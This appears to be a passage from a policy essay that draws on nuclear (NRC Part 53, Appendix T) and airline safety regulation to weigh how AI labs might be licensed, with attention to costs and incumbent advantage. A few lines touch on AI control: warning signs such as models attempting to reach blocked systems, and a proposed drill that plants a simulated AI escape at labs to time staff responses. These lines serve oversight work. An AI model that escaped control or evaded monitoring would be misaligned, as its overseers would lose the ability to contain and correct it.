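In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that suits many types of reactor. Its staff had drafted separate quality assurance requirements for it. Annie Caputo, then an NRC commissioner, objected in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* that the draft was nearly identical to Appendix B, and that a second set of rules would hurt suppliers who already had programs under the first. The final version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality assurance* (2026), requires operators to follow Appendix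 B and write a manual for the program.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, had meanwhile told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed changes to almost every stage of licensing. One of them is Appendix T, a shorter alternative to Appendix B. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, explains its terms in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Appendix T has 11 criteria, grouped under management, performance and assessment, and explicit rules for software. A company could use it only if:

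- it is building another plant of a design that already exists;
- the safety equipment has not changed since the first plant of that design;
- its program includes written procedures for carrying out Appendix T.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also end the agency's oversight of some suppliers. Its estimate of $1.86 billion in savings for the NRC and the industry covers the whole package, which *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) divides into 17 provisions.

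Another provision would amend § 50.59, the rule on changes that a licensee can make without the regulator's prior approval. A utility could justify such a change with a calculation showing that it adds less than 1 in 2 million to the yearly chance of core damage, provided the total chance stays below 1 in 10,000 and other safety margins remain adequate. No AI lab could do an equivalent calculation for a model.

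The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the package and thinks Appendix T would achieve the purpose of Appendix B. It even suggests considering Appendix T for the first plant of a new design. But it warns that the breadth and speed of the rewrite could leave contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

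### Critics of the old rules and the new ones

Blake Scholl, who runs the supersonic aircraft company Boom, claims that the NRC stopped new nuclear plants from being built. Executive Order 14300 makes a similar argument. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order cites 133 reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones that have entered service since.

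That comparison is misleading, because dozens of the reactors authorized before 1978 opened in the 1980s. Utilities began canceling orders in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates rose. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors. Companies finished the two at Vogtle, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never started the rest, in large part because natural gas was cheap. Scholl could better support the weaker claim that slow reviews and changing requirements made nuclear power more expensive.

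Other critics think the agency is now loosening its rules too far. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, warn that AI companies' demand for electricity is pressuring regulators to license reactors faster. They object to the NRC's loss of independence and to plans to abandon the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. They also criticize the use of language models to draft licensing documents, because engineers come to understand a plant partly by writing its safety argument. If they are right, the AI industry is helping to weaken one of the two regimes proposed as models for regulating it.

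Their report appeared eight months before the NRC proposed Appendix T, so it does not address the quality rules. Later events support parts of it. In July the NRC proposed removing the radiation principle from its regulations. In October it finished a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from military and Energy Department reactors, which opponents feared would bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. But NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people. The NRC will be less able to provide independent review if too few experts remain.

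The NRC has not accepted every proposal to speed up licensing. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC's November rule on contested licensing hearings sets strict deadlines but drops a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers.

The executive order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which would still be too slow for AI because a lab may release several models in that time. This favors licensing the company, with quick approval for new activities, over fully reviewing each model.

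### What each field can learn from

Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to learn which rules work. The table compares what their regulators can count with what an AI regulator could count.

| | Airlines | Nuclear plants | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies or plants | About 90 airlines under Part 121 in 2012 | Some 90 reactors | A handful of labs |
| Activity | Millions of flights a year | Some 90 reactor-years a year | Billions of agent runs |
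| How long a design lasts | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Early warnings | Unstable approaches, employee reports | Failed pumps, unplanned shutdowns | Attempts to reach blocked systems, dismissed alarms |

Nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to learn much from them. If each of 90 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be one accident about every 111 years on average. Engineers instead estimate the risk for a whole plant by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they know fairly well. They can do this because the parts stay much the same from year to year.

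An AI regulator would have far more early warnings than the NRC, because labs log every agent run. The logs can show how often a model misbehaves, but they are much less useful for judging whether a management rule works, since only a handful of companies would follow it and all of them would change their models in the meantime. If six labs each had a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year, the first would come after about 17 years on average, and by then the evidence would be about models no longer in use.

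A regulator could learn faster by measuring what the rules are supposed to change. Before requiring a safety management system (SMS), it could plant the same simulated escape at each lab, record how long staff take to stop it, and repeat the exercise every few months. Six labs would still be a small sample, and staff would improve with practice, but if a lab took six hours both before the rule and a year after it, the SMS would have done little to speed its response.

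### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so small companies pay more for their size. The FAA estimated that the smallest airlines, with nine or fewer aircraft, would spend an average of $164,500 a year on the SMS rule, or at least $18,000 per aircraft. Five airlines with more than 47 aircraft would spend an average of $408,000, or at most $8,500 per aircraft. A trade group objected that small airlines have too few incidents for an SMS to be worth its cost. The Small Business Administration wanted to limit the rule to a few elements, such as reporting incidents. The FAA refused because it thought the parts of an SMS would not work separately.

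The same arithmetic would apply to labs. If a license cost $20 million a year regardless of size, it would take 2% of the budget of a lab that spends $1 billion and 0.1% of the budget of one that spends $20 billion. That cost would not decide whether a company could compete, since computing power costs far more, but a delay in approval might. A six-month wait would hurt a new lab that was running out of investors' money more than an established one with products on sale.

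Established companies can also shape the rules. When the NRC kept Appendix B in Part 53, one of Caputo's reasons was to protect suppliers that had already paid for a quality assurance program. Writing AI standards would take expertise that exists mainly at the leading labs, which would naturally propose the controls they already have.

Airline history is partly reassuring, because safety certification did not prevent competition. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it did not admit a single new major carrier. Congress then phased out those controls but kept the FAA's safety certificate, and new low-fare airlines soon entered the market. The industry has since consolidated, mainly through mergers. The ValuJet case also shows that a regulator has to watch a fast-growing newcomer closely.

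The FAA also lowered the cost for small airlines by letting each company scale its SMS to its size and by offering free software for employee reports and hazard records, which it expected 31 of the 90 airlines to use. An AI regulator could provide similar tools, along with a library of hacking tests that a new lab could not afford to build. It could also give a lab approaching the spending threshold a provisional license and a fixed deadline for a decision. The law should bar the regulator from considering whether the market needs another lab, because the Civil Aeronautics Board used that judgment to keep new airlines out.
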